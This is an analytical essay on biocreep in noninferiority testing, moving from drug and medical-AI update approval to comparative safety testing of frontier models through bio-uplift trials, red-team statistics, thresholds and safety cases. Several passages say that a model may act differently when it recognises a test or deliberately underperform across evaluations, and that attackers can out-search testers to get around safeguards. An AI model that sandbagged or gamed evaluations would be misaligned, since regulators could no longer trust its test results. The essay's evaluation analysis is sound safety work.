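A developer could replace the tested program several times in the years it takes to run a trial like MASAI, and nobody can repeat such a trial for every new version. If regulators instead require only that each version be noninferior to the one it replaces, small losses that are each acceptable alone can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this biocreep.

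Suppose a program finds 80% of cancers and the margin is 5 percentage points. The first update could find just over 75%, the second just over 70%, and the fifth just over 55%. That is almost 25 points below the original, even though each update was within the margin of the version before it.

Such a run is very unlikely, because a version that falls short by the full margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. Smaller losses are more dangerous. If each version is 2 points worse than the last, and each test includes 3,740 cancers in each group, each version has a more than 80% chance of passing. All five versions will pass about 45% of the time, leaving the program finding 70% of cancers instead of 80%. Comparing the fifth version directly with the original would almost certainly reveal the decline.

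Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a worse update is approved. If a developer submits 20 updates that are each worse by exactly the margin, and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### How often it happens with drugs

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) describes a case in which small losses nearly added up, involving antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and very few white blood cells. The FDA approved the first drug in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which Fleming considers unreliable evidence. A second drug then matched it. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second, and the true shortfall could have been as large as 12 percentage points. The FDA's advisers found this evidence inadequate in 2001. If the rules had allowed a shortfall of up to 15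 points, voriconazole could have passed, and a fourth drug would then only have had to come close to voriconazole.

Fleming also blames biocreep for the approval of some antibiotics for sinusitis, ear infections and flare-ups of bronchitis, each of which had more than a dozen approved. Those cases are harder to interpret because the first antibiotics may have had little benefit to lose.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of 11 trials to find out when biocreep occurs. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten were noninferiority trials in which each new drug had to keep half of its comparator's benefit. When each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next, at most 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings fewer than 1% did. Choosing the comparator that made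 approval easiest hardly changed these rates.

The results were worse when the constancy assumption failed. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%. Up to 16% of chains then led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials lowered that maximum only to about 10%. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's benefit, the maximum was 48%.

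So biocreep may be rare in well-run drug trials, but this study counts only its most extreme form. The original drug cut the rate of events by a third, and a later drug counted as ineffective only if it cut the rate by about 9% or less. If the last drug in a chain cut the rate by 10%, most of the original benefit would have been lost, but the drug would not have counted as ineffective.

Evidence from real trials is mixed too. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 completed trials and found that the new treatments were better than their comparators on average. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins in 174 trials and calculated that if 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse than their comparators, 52% of those that passed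 would be worse too. If only half of the treatments entering were worse, the figure would be 36%. These figures include treatments that are only trivially worse, but they suggest that typical margins are a weak filter, and that the share of passing treatments that are worse depends heavily on what companies submit.

Medical devices may be a closer parallel to software, because manufacturers often replace them with similar models. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of rival stents or valves often allowed one device's event rate to be more than 1.5 times the other's, with no clear advantage in return. It warns of biocreep if manufacturers test each generation only against the one before.

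### When an update is acceptable

Software changes much faster than stents. In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested that a company could describe its planned changes in advance and include a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA had approved both, the company could release the updates without further approval. The proposal did not specify what the protocol should require.

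Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon tried to fill that gap in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They point out that companies don't always change products to help patients. Some drug and device makers have changed them to extend a patent, sell an old product as new or make comparisons harder for competitors.

Their rule has two parts. Write mₖ(old) and mₖ(new) for the performance of the two versions on measure k, and εₖ for the margin on that measure. The new version is acceptable if:

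- mₖ(new) ≥ mₖ(old) − εₖ for every measure, and
- mₖ(new) > mₖ(old) for at least one measure.

ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in the study behind its approval. If regulators allowed a margin of 5 points on both measures and required at least one to improve, an update with 83% sensitivity and 92% specificity would be acceptable. They would reject an update with 81% and 95%, because sensitivity falls by 6 points, and one with 86% and 89%, because neither measure improves.

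The second condition makes this rule stricter than an ordinary noninferiority test, but a product can still get worse over a series of updates that each pass. If each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the measure that loses alternates, both measures fall by 1.25 points every two updates.

| Updates accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
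| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Each update satisfies the rule, but after two updates the program is worse than the original on both measures, and after 20 it has lost 12.5 points on each.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Feng and colleagues tested several policies for approving updates. A regulator could approve every update or none. It could compare each update with the last approved version, so that the standard rises as the product improves, or with the first version. A manufacturer might defend comparison with the first version by arguing that the law only requires its product to be better than care without AI.

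The researchers also designed two stricter policies, which compare an update with every version approved so far. They test the update against the oldest version first and stop at the first failure. An approval counts as bad if the update would have been an unacceptable replacement for even one of those versions.

One of these policies limits the bad approval count, or BAC. In the simulations, it allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds of testing. Each proposed update uses part of this error budget. If αₜ is the risk of wrongly approving update t, the policy keeps the sum of the αₜ in the window at or below 0.2. If 15 updates split the budget equally, each would be allowed a risk of about 1.3%. The developer gets the budget back as old tests leave the window. If the window never ended, the budget would run down until the policy could approve almost nothing.

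The other policy, BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios), allows more expected bad approvals when a developer makes real progress. An approved version becomes a new benchmark if it proves to be better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and worse on none. The policy divides the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and keeps the result below 0.2. For a developer with two new benchmarks in the window, the limit on expected bad approvals would therefore be 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the policy counted ordinary approvals instead of benchmarks, a developer could raise the limit by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

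### What happened in the simulations

The margin was 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. The 2019 preprint of the paper gives averages from 50 runs of each simulation. The table shows only sensitivity, but specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Ups and downs: final version | Learning from more data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
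| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, the developer proposed updates like those in the earlier example, with a loss of 2.5 points on one measure and a gain of 1.25 on the other. Comparing each update with the last version led to about nine approvals over 200 rounds, and the product still lost about 7 points on each measure. The decline was slower than in the example because a gain of 1.25 points is hard to prove, so most updates were rejected. Approving every update would eventually have made the program useless.

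The second simulation is more realistic, because the proposed versions improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing each update with the first version failed because that version found only about 70% of cases. Once the product had reached 80%, an update that found 72% could still look like an improvement. This policy approved more than 40 versions, and performance rose and fell with the developer's proposals. Comparing with the last version worked well this time because each decline was large enough to detect.

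In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but patients benefited sooner under some policies than others. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity under the stricter policies was 1.5 points lower than under the policy of comparing each update with the last version, and almost 10 points lower than under the policy of approving everything. Approving everything does best when every update is good, but a regulator can't know in advance whether every update will be.

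A fourth simulation, with large improvements in every round, showed a similar delay. Average sensitivity was 77.1% when updates were compared with the last version, 75.7% with BABR and 75.3% with BAC. BABR did slightly better than BAC because developers who proved improvements earned a larger error budget.

### When patients or data change

The stricter policies failed in a final simulation, in which Feng and colleagues made the versions' performance rise and fall over time, so that the better version in one period could be the worse one in the next. The BAC policy approved updates that looked good only because of when they were tested. Average sensitivity under this policy was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version.

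The guarantees therefore hold only if the kinds of patients and the source of the data stay much the same. If these change, the policies still work reasonably well as long as all versions get better or worse together and keep the same ranking. Feng and colleagues recommend checking the ranking by tracking every version ever proposed. A new scanner at a hospital could suddenly change it, since one version may perform better on the new images than another.

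They also assume that the program's output doesn't affect the outcome that researchers use to judge it. This is reasonable for a program that measures blood cells, but a sepsis alert might lead doctors to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis. The correct alert would then look like a false alarm, and an update that raised fewer useful alerts could appear more accurate.

The paper also requires fresh data, which the developer obtains only after proposing an update. Labelled cases are expensive, so developers would prefer to reuse the same test set. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that developers learn something about the test set from each result, so later versions can fit its peculiarities. Suppose 100 versions all truly find 80% of cancers and the test set contains 1,000 cancers. If their chance errors were unrelated, the best-looking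 version would appear to find about 83%. The 2022 paper proposes tests that limit the chance of approving even one bad update across all the reuses. In its experiments, these tests approved more good updates than earlier safeguards.

*Biometrics* published two replies alongside the original paper, both entitled *Discussion on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"*. One was by the FDA statisticians Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues (2021) and the other by the biostatistician Rose (2021). Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) wrote in *Rejoinder to Discussions on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"* that both replies raised practical challenges in real-world use. They agreed that their methods needed substantial extension before anyone could know whether automatic approval was safe in practice. They defended the narrower point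 that policies which look harmless can allow biocreep even when nothing about the patients changes.

That defence is sound, because the simple policies failed in simulations even under ideal conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case, in which patients or data change over time. For long-running products, Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with an automatic protocol in between.

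### What US law allows

The FDA's 510(k) route already creates chains of comparison, because each new device must be substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. The new device and its predicate must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company proposes the predicate and doesn't have to choose the best one available.

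The legal test requires the new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, which sounds stricter than a noninferiority test. But the legal test has no fixed margin, so it allows biocreep, the buildup of small losses over successive approvals, but doesn't make it inevitable.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) traced these links among 567 FDA authorisations for AI devices and found 416 distinct devices, so about 150 authorisations were for later versions of a device already authorised. One was for Siemens software that removes bone from CT images. The new version replaced conventional image processing with a neural network, and the company compared it with the previous version.

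These counts show that chains are common, but they don't show whether performance falls along them. Measuring a decline would require comparable results for each version, and companies bring many AI devices to market without reporting any clinical performance study. The FDA could fix this at little cost by asking companies to test the oldest and newest versions on the same cases.

A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA (2024) guidance on AI, the agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without another submission. In the plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.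 If an update fails the plan's tests, the company shouldn't release it under the plan.

The 2022 law also includes a useful protection against biocreep. If a company changes a device under such a plan, it must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes as the predicate for a later device. So if updates that the FDA never reviewed individually make a product worse, the worse version can't become the next official standard. The drawback is that unreviewed improvements don't raise the standard either.

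This protection applies between devices but not between updates within a plan, which depend on that plan's tests. A company could propose comparing each update only with the previous one, the policy that failed in the first simulation. The FDA's guidance is a set of recommendations, and the agency judges each plan individually. The FDA should at least require companies to state in every plan the comparator, the margin for each measure and the number of attempts allowed.

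The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. If a provider describes future changes to a high-risk system at its first conformity assessment, those changes don't trigger another assessment. European regulators will therefore face the same choice of comparator when the high-risk rules take effect.

### What each update should have to beat

A fixed reference is the simplest choice. If every update must come within 3 points of the original, no acceptable update can fall more than 3 points below it, however many updates there are. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, makes the related proposal that margins should depend partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. A fixed reference causes little delay, and in the third simulation it did slightly better than comparing with the last version. But a program that has improved from 80% to 90% could fall to 77%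 and still pass. The reference can also become outdated, or drift if someone keeps redefining it, as could happen if frontier developers measured added risk against each other's latest models.

Comparing each update with the best approved version protects those gains. An update to the 90% program would have to find more than 87% of cancers. The stricter policies in the simulations also provide this protection, because they require an update to be acceptable compared with every earlier version, including the best. In the third simulation, they lowered average sensitivity by 1.5 points. In a screening service with 10,000 cancers a year, that would mean missing about 150 more cancers each year while better versions waited for approval.

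Software developers can keep every approved version and run it again on today's cases, so they don't have to rely on the constancy assumption as drug companies do. Retesting also corrects for luck in the top score. If ten versions all had a true sensitivity of 80% and each was tested on 3,740 cancers, the top score would be about 1 percentage point too high. Retesting that version on the same cases as the update would remove this overestimate.

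A regulator could also approve small updates on a noninferiority test and require proof of superiority every few years. This would keep a developer from relying on small permitted losses indefinitely, but a mature product that improves only slightly would need a very large study. Proving that detection rose from 80% to 83% of cancers, with a 90% chance of success, takes about 3,500 cancers in each group, while proving a rise from 80% to 81% takes about 33,000. If both versions read the same scans and disagreed on only 5% of cancers, about 5,250 cancers in total would be enough for the smaller improvement. Losses could still add up between superiority tests, and four updates with a 3-point margin could in principle lower detection by almost 12 points.

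A good product may also have no room left to improve, so regulators shouldn't take it off the market for failing the superiority test. They could return it to its last proven version and stop further routine updates until the developer has better evidence. This would delay the developer, but patients would keep a product known to work.

For most high-risk AI, it seems right to compare each update with the best approved version, reject any update that performs worse than the original, and hold an expert review every two years. The review matters most where patients or equipment change quickly, because the automatic policies are least reliable there. Urgent repairs need a separate route. If a program starts missing every bleed on scans from one type of machine, the developer should be able to release a fix the same day, test it fully within a few weeks, and switch back to the old version if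 the fix causes other errors.

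## Which claims about frontier models can be tested by comparison

A regulator knows whom the errors of a mammogram-reading program could harm because the program is used only for that task. People use a frontier model for thousands of tasks, and a few people may want to use it to hurt others. Comparative tests can still answer some questions about such a model, but only where the conditions that make a drug trial interpretable hold or testers can recreate them.

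### Six conditions

Drug trials test a stated use in a stated group of patients. Frontier models have no stated use or group of users, so testers have to specify them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, includes a sample description of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins. Such a description lets a developer choose suitable participants and tasks, and lets a regulator see whom the test leaves out, such as trained virologists. This approach works, but each trial covers only one kind of threat.

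The product also has to stay the same, but developers replace models every few months, and customers connect them to new tools. Developers can freeze a version for testing. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it ran its slow human trials on an early version without the usual safeguards, then used faster automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities. This is reasonable for two nearly identical versions, but it doesn't help with a later model that has new abilities or a downloadable model that outsiders have retrained.

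A comparator of known effect is easier to arrange. Researchers can randomly assign some people to use a model and the internet, and others to use the internet alone. An uplift trial like this measures how well people do with the internet alone, so researchers don't have to assume that the comparator works as well as it used to. Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, a stable reference that gets harder to recreate every year. A rival model can also serve as the comparator, but researchers often don't know how much that model helps.

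Measuring outcomes is a bigger problem. Researchers can count deaths within 35 days of a heart attack, but they can't wait for someone to cause an epidemic with a model's help. They have to measure an earlier step, such as whether people can produce a harmless virus in a laboratory. This only partly solves the problem, because the link between that step and a real attack rests mostly on expert judgement.

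Test cases are often less independent than patients, because testers write many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction. If each template produces m prompts and the results within a template have correlation ρ, then n prompts are equivalent to about n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts is equivalent to only about 153 independent ones. Testers can fix this by writing more varied prompts.

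Comparative tests of frontier models most clearly fail to meet the condition that there is no adversary. Unlike a tumour in a drug trial, people who want to misuse a model can read the test report and change tactics. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers can limit their claim to a stated amount of effort by attackers, but real attackers may put in more.

### Misconduct and misuse

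Developers can give an old and a new model the same tasks and count how often each does something forbidden, such as deleting files without permission. If both models misbehave in 2% of tasks, ruling out an increase of 1 percentage point takes about 4,100 varied tasks per model. Computers can run that many tasks cheaply, but many public test sets are much smaller. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, with 80% power, takes about 3,700 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely cited set, has 520 prompts and would detect that fall only 23% of the time.

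Testers can also compare how well models resist misuse. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first downloadable model, with 12 others on 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests. Of the other models, one refused 77.1%, one refused 61.3%, and the remaining ten refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, slightly fewer than the other models did.

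However, each request was a single message, and a determined attacker who gets a refusal will try again. A more realistic comparison would give skilled attackers the same number of hours with each model and count the dangerous requests they get it to answer. This kind of testing is called red teaming.

The attackers would also need equal access to each model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often can only send prompts and read the replies. Two groups had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, the highest of which lets testers examine and retrain the model. If one developer allowed a week of prompting and another a month of full access, the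 results would reflect differences in the testing more than differences between the models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with risky laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

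Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks model part of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
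|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. But AI probably helped somewhat. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. For almost every intermediate step, more people reached it with AI than without. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

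The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which may explain why they didn't help with that task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

### Which uplift the trial rules out

The upper end of the interval for the three core tasks together is 6.9 percentage points. The models would therefore have passed if a regulator had set a margin of 10 points in advance, but not if the margin had been 5 points.

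The relative result is weaker. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled novices' chances. The upper end of that interval also exceeds the limit of 1.8 that the FDA once applied to diabetes drugs. Ruling out a doubling with 90% power would take about 620 people in each group, eight times as many as the trial had.

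The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even a larger trial with the same result would not have proved the models safe. The trial tested novices, and trained biologists may benefit more from a model. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps where AI might help more or less than it did here. And they may not have used the models as well as a real attacker, who could practise for months. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photo can help a model work out what has gone wrong.

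To judge whether an increase of 6.9 points matters, a regulator needs to link success in the laboratory to harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. In a follow-up survey, they asked respondents to suppose that a new trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 expected deaths in that year. By that measure even a few points of uplift would matter, but the estimates are very rough, and the middle half in the first survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

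### How far the result applies to later models

The trial covers the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and models have improved greatly since. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, one of the researchers notes that four frontier models launched during the trial. A regulator shouldn't use this trial to approve a model released in late 2026.

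The internet-only result will stay useful for longer, because it shows how often novices succeed without AI. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about that rate, and virologists' median forecast was 30%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their earlier median forecast for 2025 was 27%, so the new forecasts deserve limited trust.

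The METR essay proposes a large trial of several models about every six months, with quicker tests in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which frontier developers could easily share, though it took four people more than a year of work. The essay limits this proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on the company's servers. The developer of a downloadable model would need the evidence before release.

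### Trials on computers and on paper

Uplift looks much larger when people don't have to do laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. If so, a regulator who saw only computer tests would overestimate the immediate danger from novices, while relying on the laboratory trial alone would lead them to underestimate how much AI helps with planning.

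Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped people with PhD-level training in biology write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Participants had up to 16 hours, and graders counted critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure, out of a possible 18. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. In tests of two older models, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 and people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish instead of four, so its higher average may not mean the newer model is worse. Differences like this are a good reason to randomise people within a single trial instead of comparing results across trials.

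A newer trial, published by Reflection AI in November 2026, shows that a test can reveal little when it is too hard. The company gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points.

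Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI. It is also weak evidence that Beam helps less than Kimi K3. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of people who scored above zero runs from 42 percentage points lower with Beam to 24 points higher. An easier task, or credit for partial progress, would have made the test more sensitive. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

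### What comparison cannot settle

Comparative tests can't measure very rare catastrophes, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. They also can't show what happens when every copy of a model fails together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per night of a serious medication error. If their staff err independently, about one hospital has an error on a typical night, and ten or more almost never do. If all the hospitals switch to one model with the same average error rate, a comparison of averages would find no difference. But if a shared fault triggers the model's errors, most nights have none, and about once every three years all 1,000 hospitals have an error on the same night.

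New abilities may have no comparator. If nobody could design a certain weapon without AI and 2% of people can with it, the relative increase is infinite, and there is no accepted level of risk to compare the 2% with. The regulator then has to decide whether 2% is tolerable in itself.

Another difficulty is that attackers can keep searching for longer than testers do. Suppose each hour of expert effort has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around a model's safeguards. The model then has a 90% chance of surviving a 100-hour test. After release, attackers might spend 5,000 hours on it, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be over 99%. That person can also post the method online for others to use.

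### What a clean red-team result proves

Developers often report that testers found no harmful answers. Kaur's paper works out how much such a result should change a regulator's mind. It compares two possible rates of harmful answers, a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

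Suppose a regulator thinks that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 520 tests with no harm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%. A test that gives strong evidence about common harms can therefore give almost no evidence about rare ones.

The table gives the number of clean results needed to distinguish each rate from a rate half as high. A hundredfold change in the odds would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

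| Higher rate of harmful answers | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

One harmful answer in 520 can be reassuring about the rate of harmful answers, because it fits a rate of 0.5% better than 1%. At 1%, the model would probably have given about five. But no number of clean results can show that a model is incapable of giving a harmful answer, and if testers can reproduce the one they found, they have shown that the model is capable of giving it.

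Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. If a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. Testers therefore need to measure both rates, using positive controls and models they consider acceptable.

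The mathematics is simple and sound, but nobody has good estimates of how often frontier models would give the most dangerous kinds of help, and Kaur assumes rates instead of measuring them. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that testers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Developers could at least report the exact numbers of failures and attempts, which Kaur found for only one harm rate in nine public disclosures.

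### Fixed thresholds

A fixed capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. Unlike a comparison with other models, it doesn't become more lenient when those models get more dangerous, and it can cover abilities that no earlier system had.

Anthropic used such thresholds for Mythos Preview. In the protocol trial, it would have considered the result notable if people using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. They averaged 4.3, which was clearly better than the results with its predecessors but still far from the threshold.

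Thresholds are hard to set. On one automated virology task, Anthropic set the threshold at 0.80. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81, so they fell on opposite sides of it, although a comparison would show them to be nearly equal. Nobody has shown that a score of 0.80 corresponds to any change in the real world. Models also pass some thresholds too early for those thresholds to be useful. According to METR, AI now beats experts on most of the biology benchmarks that companies once used to help rule out danger.

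An uplift trial could make a threshold more meaningful by tying it to what people can do. A regulator might require the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift to stay below 5 percentage points for a stated task and group of users. The regulator would still have to justify choosing 5 points.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine evidence that no single test provides. For a frontier model and the risk from novices, the argument might include these claims:

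- Novices with the model succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than novices with only the internet.
- Expert attackers need at least as much time to get dangerous help as they did with the previous version.
- The company can detect misuse and tighten its safeguards within a day.

An uplift trial can test the claim about novices, and a red-team comparison with fixed hours can test the claim about attackers. Testing the claim about detection requires records of past incidents and surprise drills.

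Several pieces of evidence can share one weakness. If three independent tests each lower the estimated odds of danger ninefold, together they lower them 729-fold. But if the model can recognise all three tests and deliberately underperform, the combined evidence might be no stronger than a single test, or might be worthless. The developer should therefore say what could make several of its tests wrong at once.

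Safety cases also need revision after release. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

The main drawback of a safety case is that the developer writes it and can choose the most flattering evidence. A regulator needs expert staff to challenge it, whereas checking a score against a threshold is much easier. The regulator could combine the two by using a low threshold to decide which models need a full safety case. It could also specify which comparisons the case must include.

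## Using other AI models as the baseline for frontier risk

The easiest comparison for a developer to include in a safety case is with an AI model already on the market. If people have used the older model for a year without a disaster, a new one that is no more dangerous may seem acceptable too. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice and several companies' safety policies allow a version of this argument. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that the older model was safe. It can also fail when used repeatedly, if each new model becomes the standard for the next.

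### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to assess at least four risks before releasing a model: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. A company can do less work on any of these risks if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

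To qualify as a reference, a model must either have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, so a rival's closed model will rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

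The exception for older models means a reference model may never have been assessed under the Code. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could serve as such a reference. It would resemble the first antifungal drug in Fleming's chain, which later drugs had to match although the evidence for it was poor. The exception matters less every month because a new frontier model would easily outscore anything from early 2025. It now mainly helps developers of smaller and cheaper models.

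The new model has to meet three conditions:

- Scenarios: the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Benchmarks: the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- Known differences: the company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

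The benchmark condition is close to a noninferiority test, except that it measures dangerous ability instead of harm. The condition on known differences is weaker, because a company can meet it by not looking for differences. In a noninferiority trial, a lack of evidence counts against the developer.

The table shows what a company gains.

| Duty | Usual rule | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
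| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | Required, unless the company can't find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| New report to the AI Office every six months, for the company's most capable models | Required, with a few exceptions | Not required if the status covers every risk identified |
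| Public summary of the report | Required where it would help to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |
| The company's own evaluations, safeguards and incident reports | Required | Still required |

The company must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. So a company still can't release a model unexamined, but the rule removes most outside scrutiny. Outsiders are the most likely to notice a difference that the company missed.

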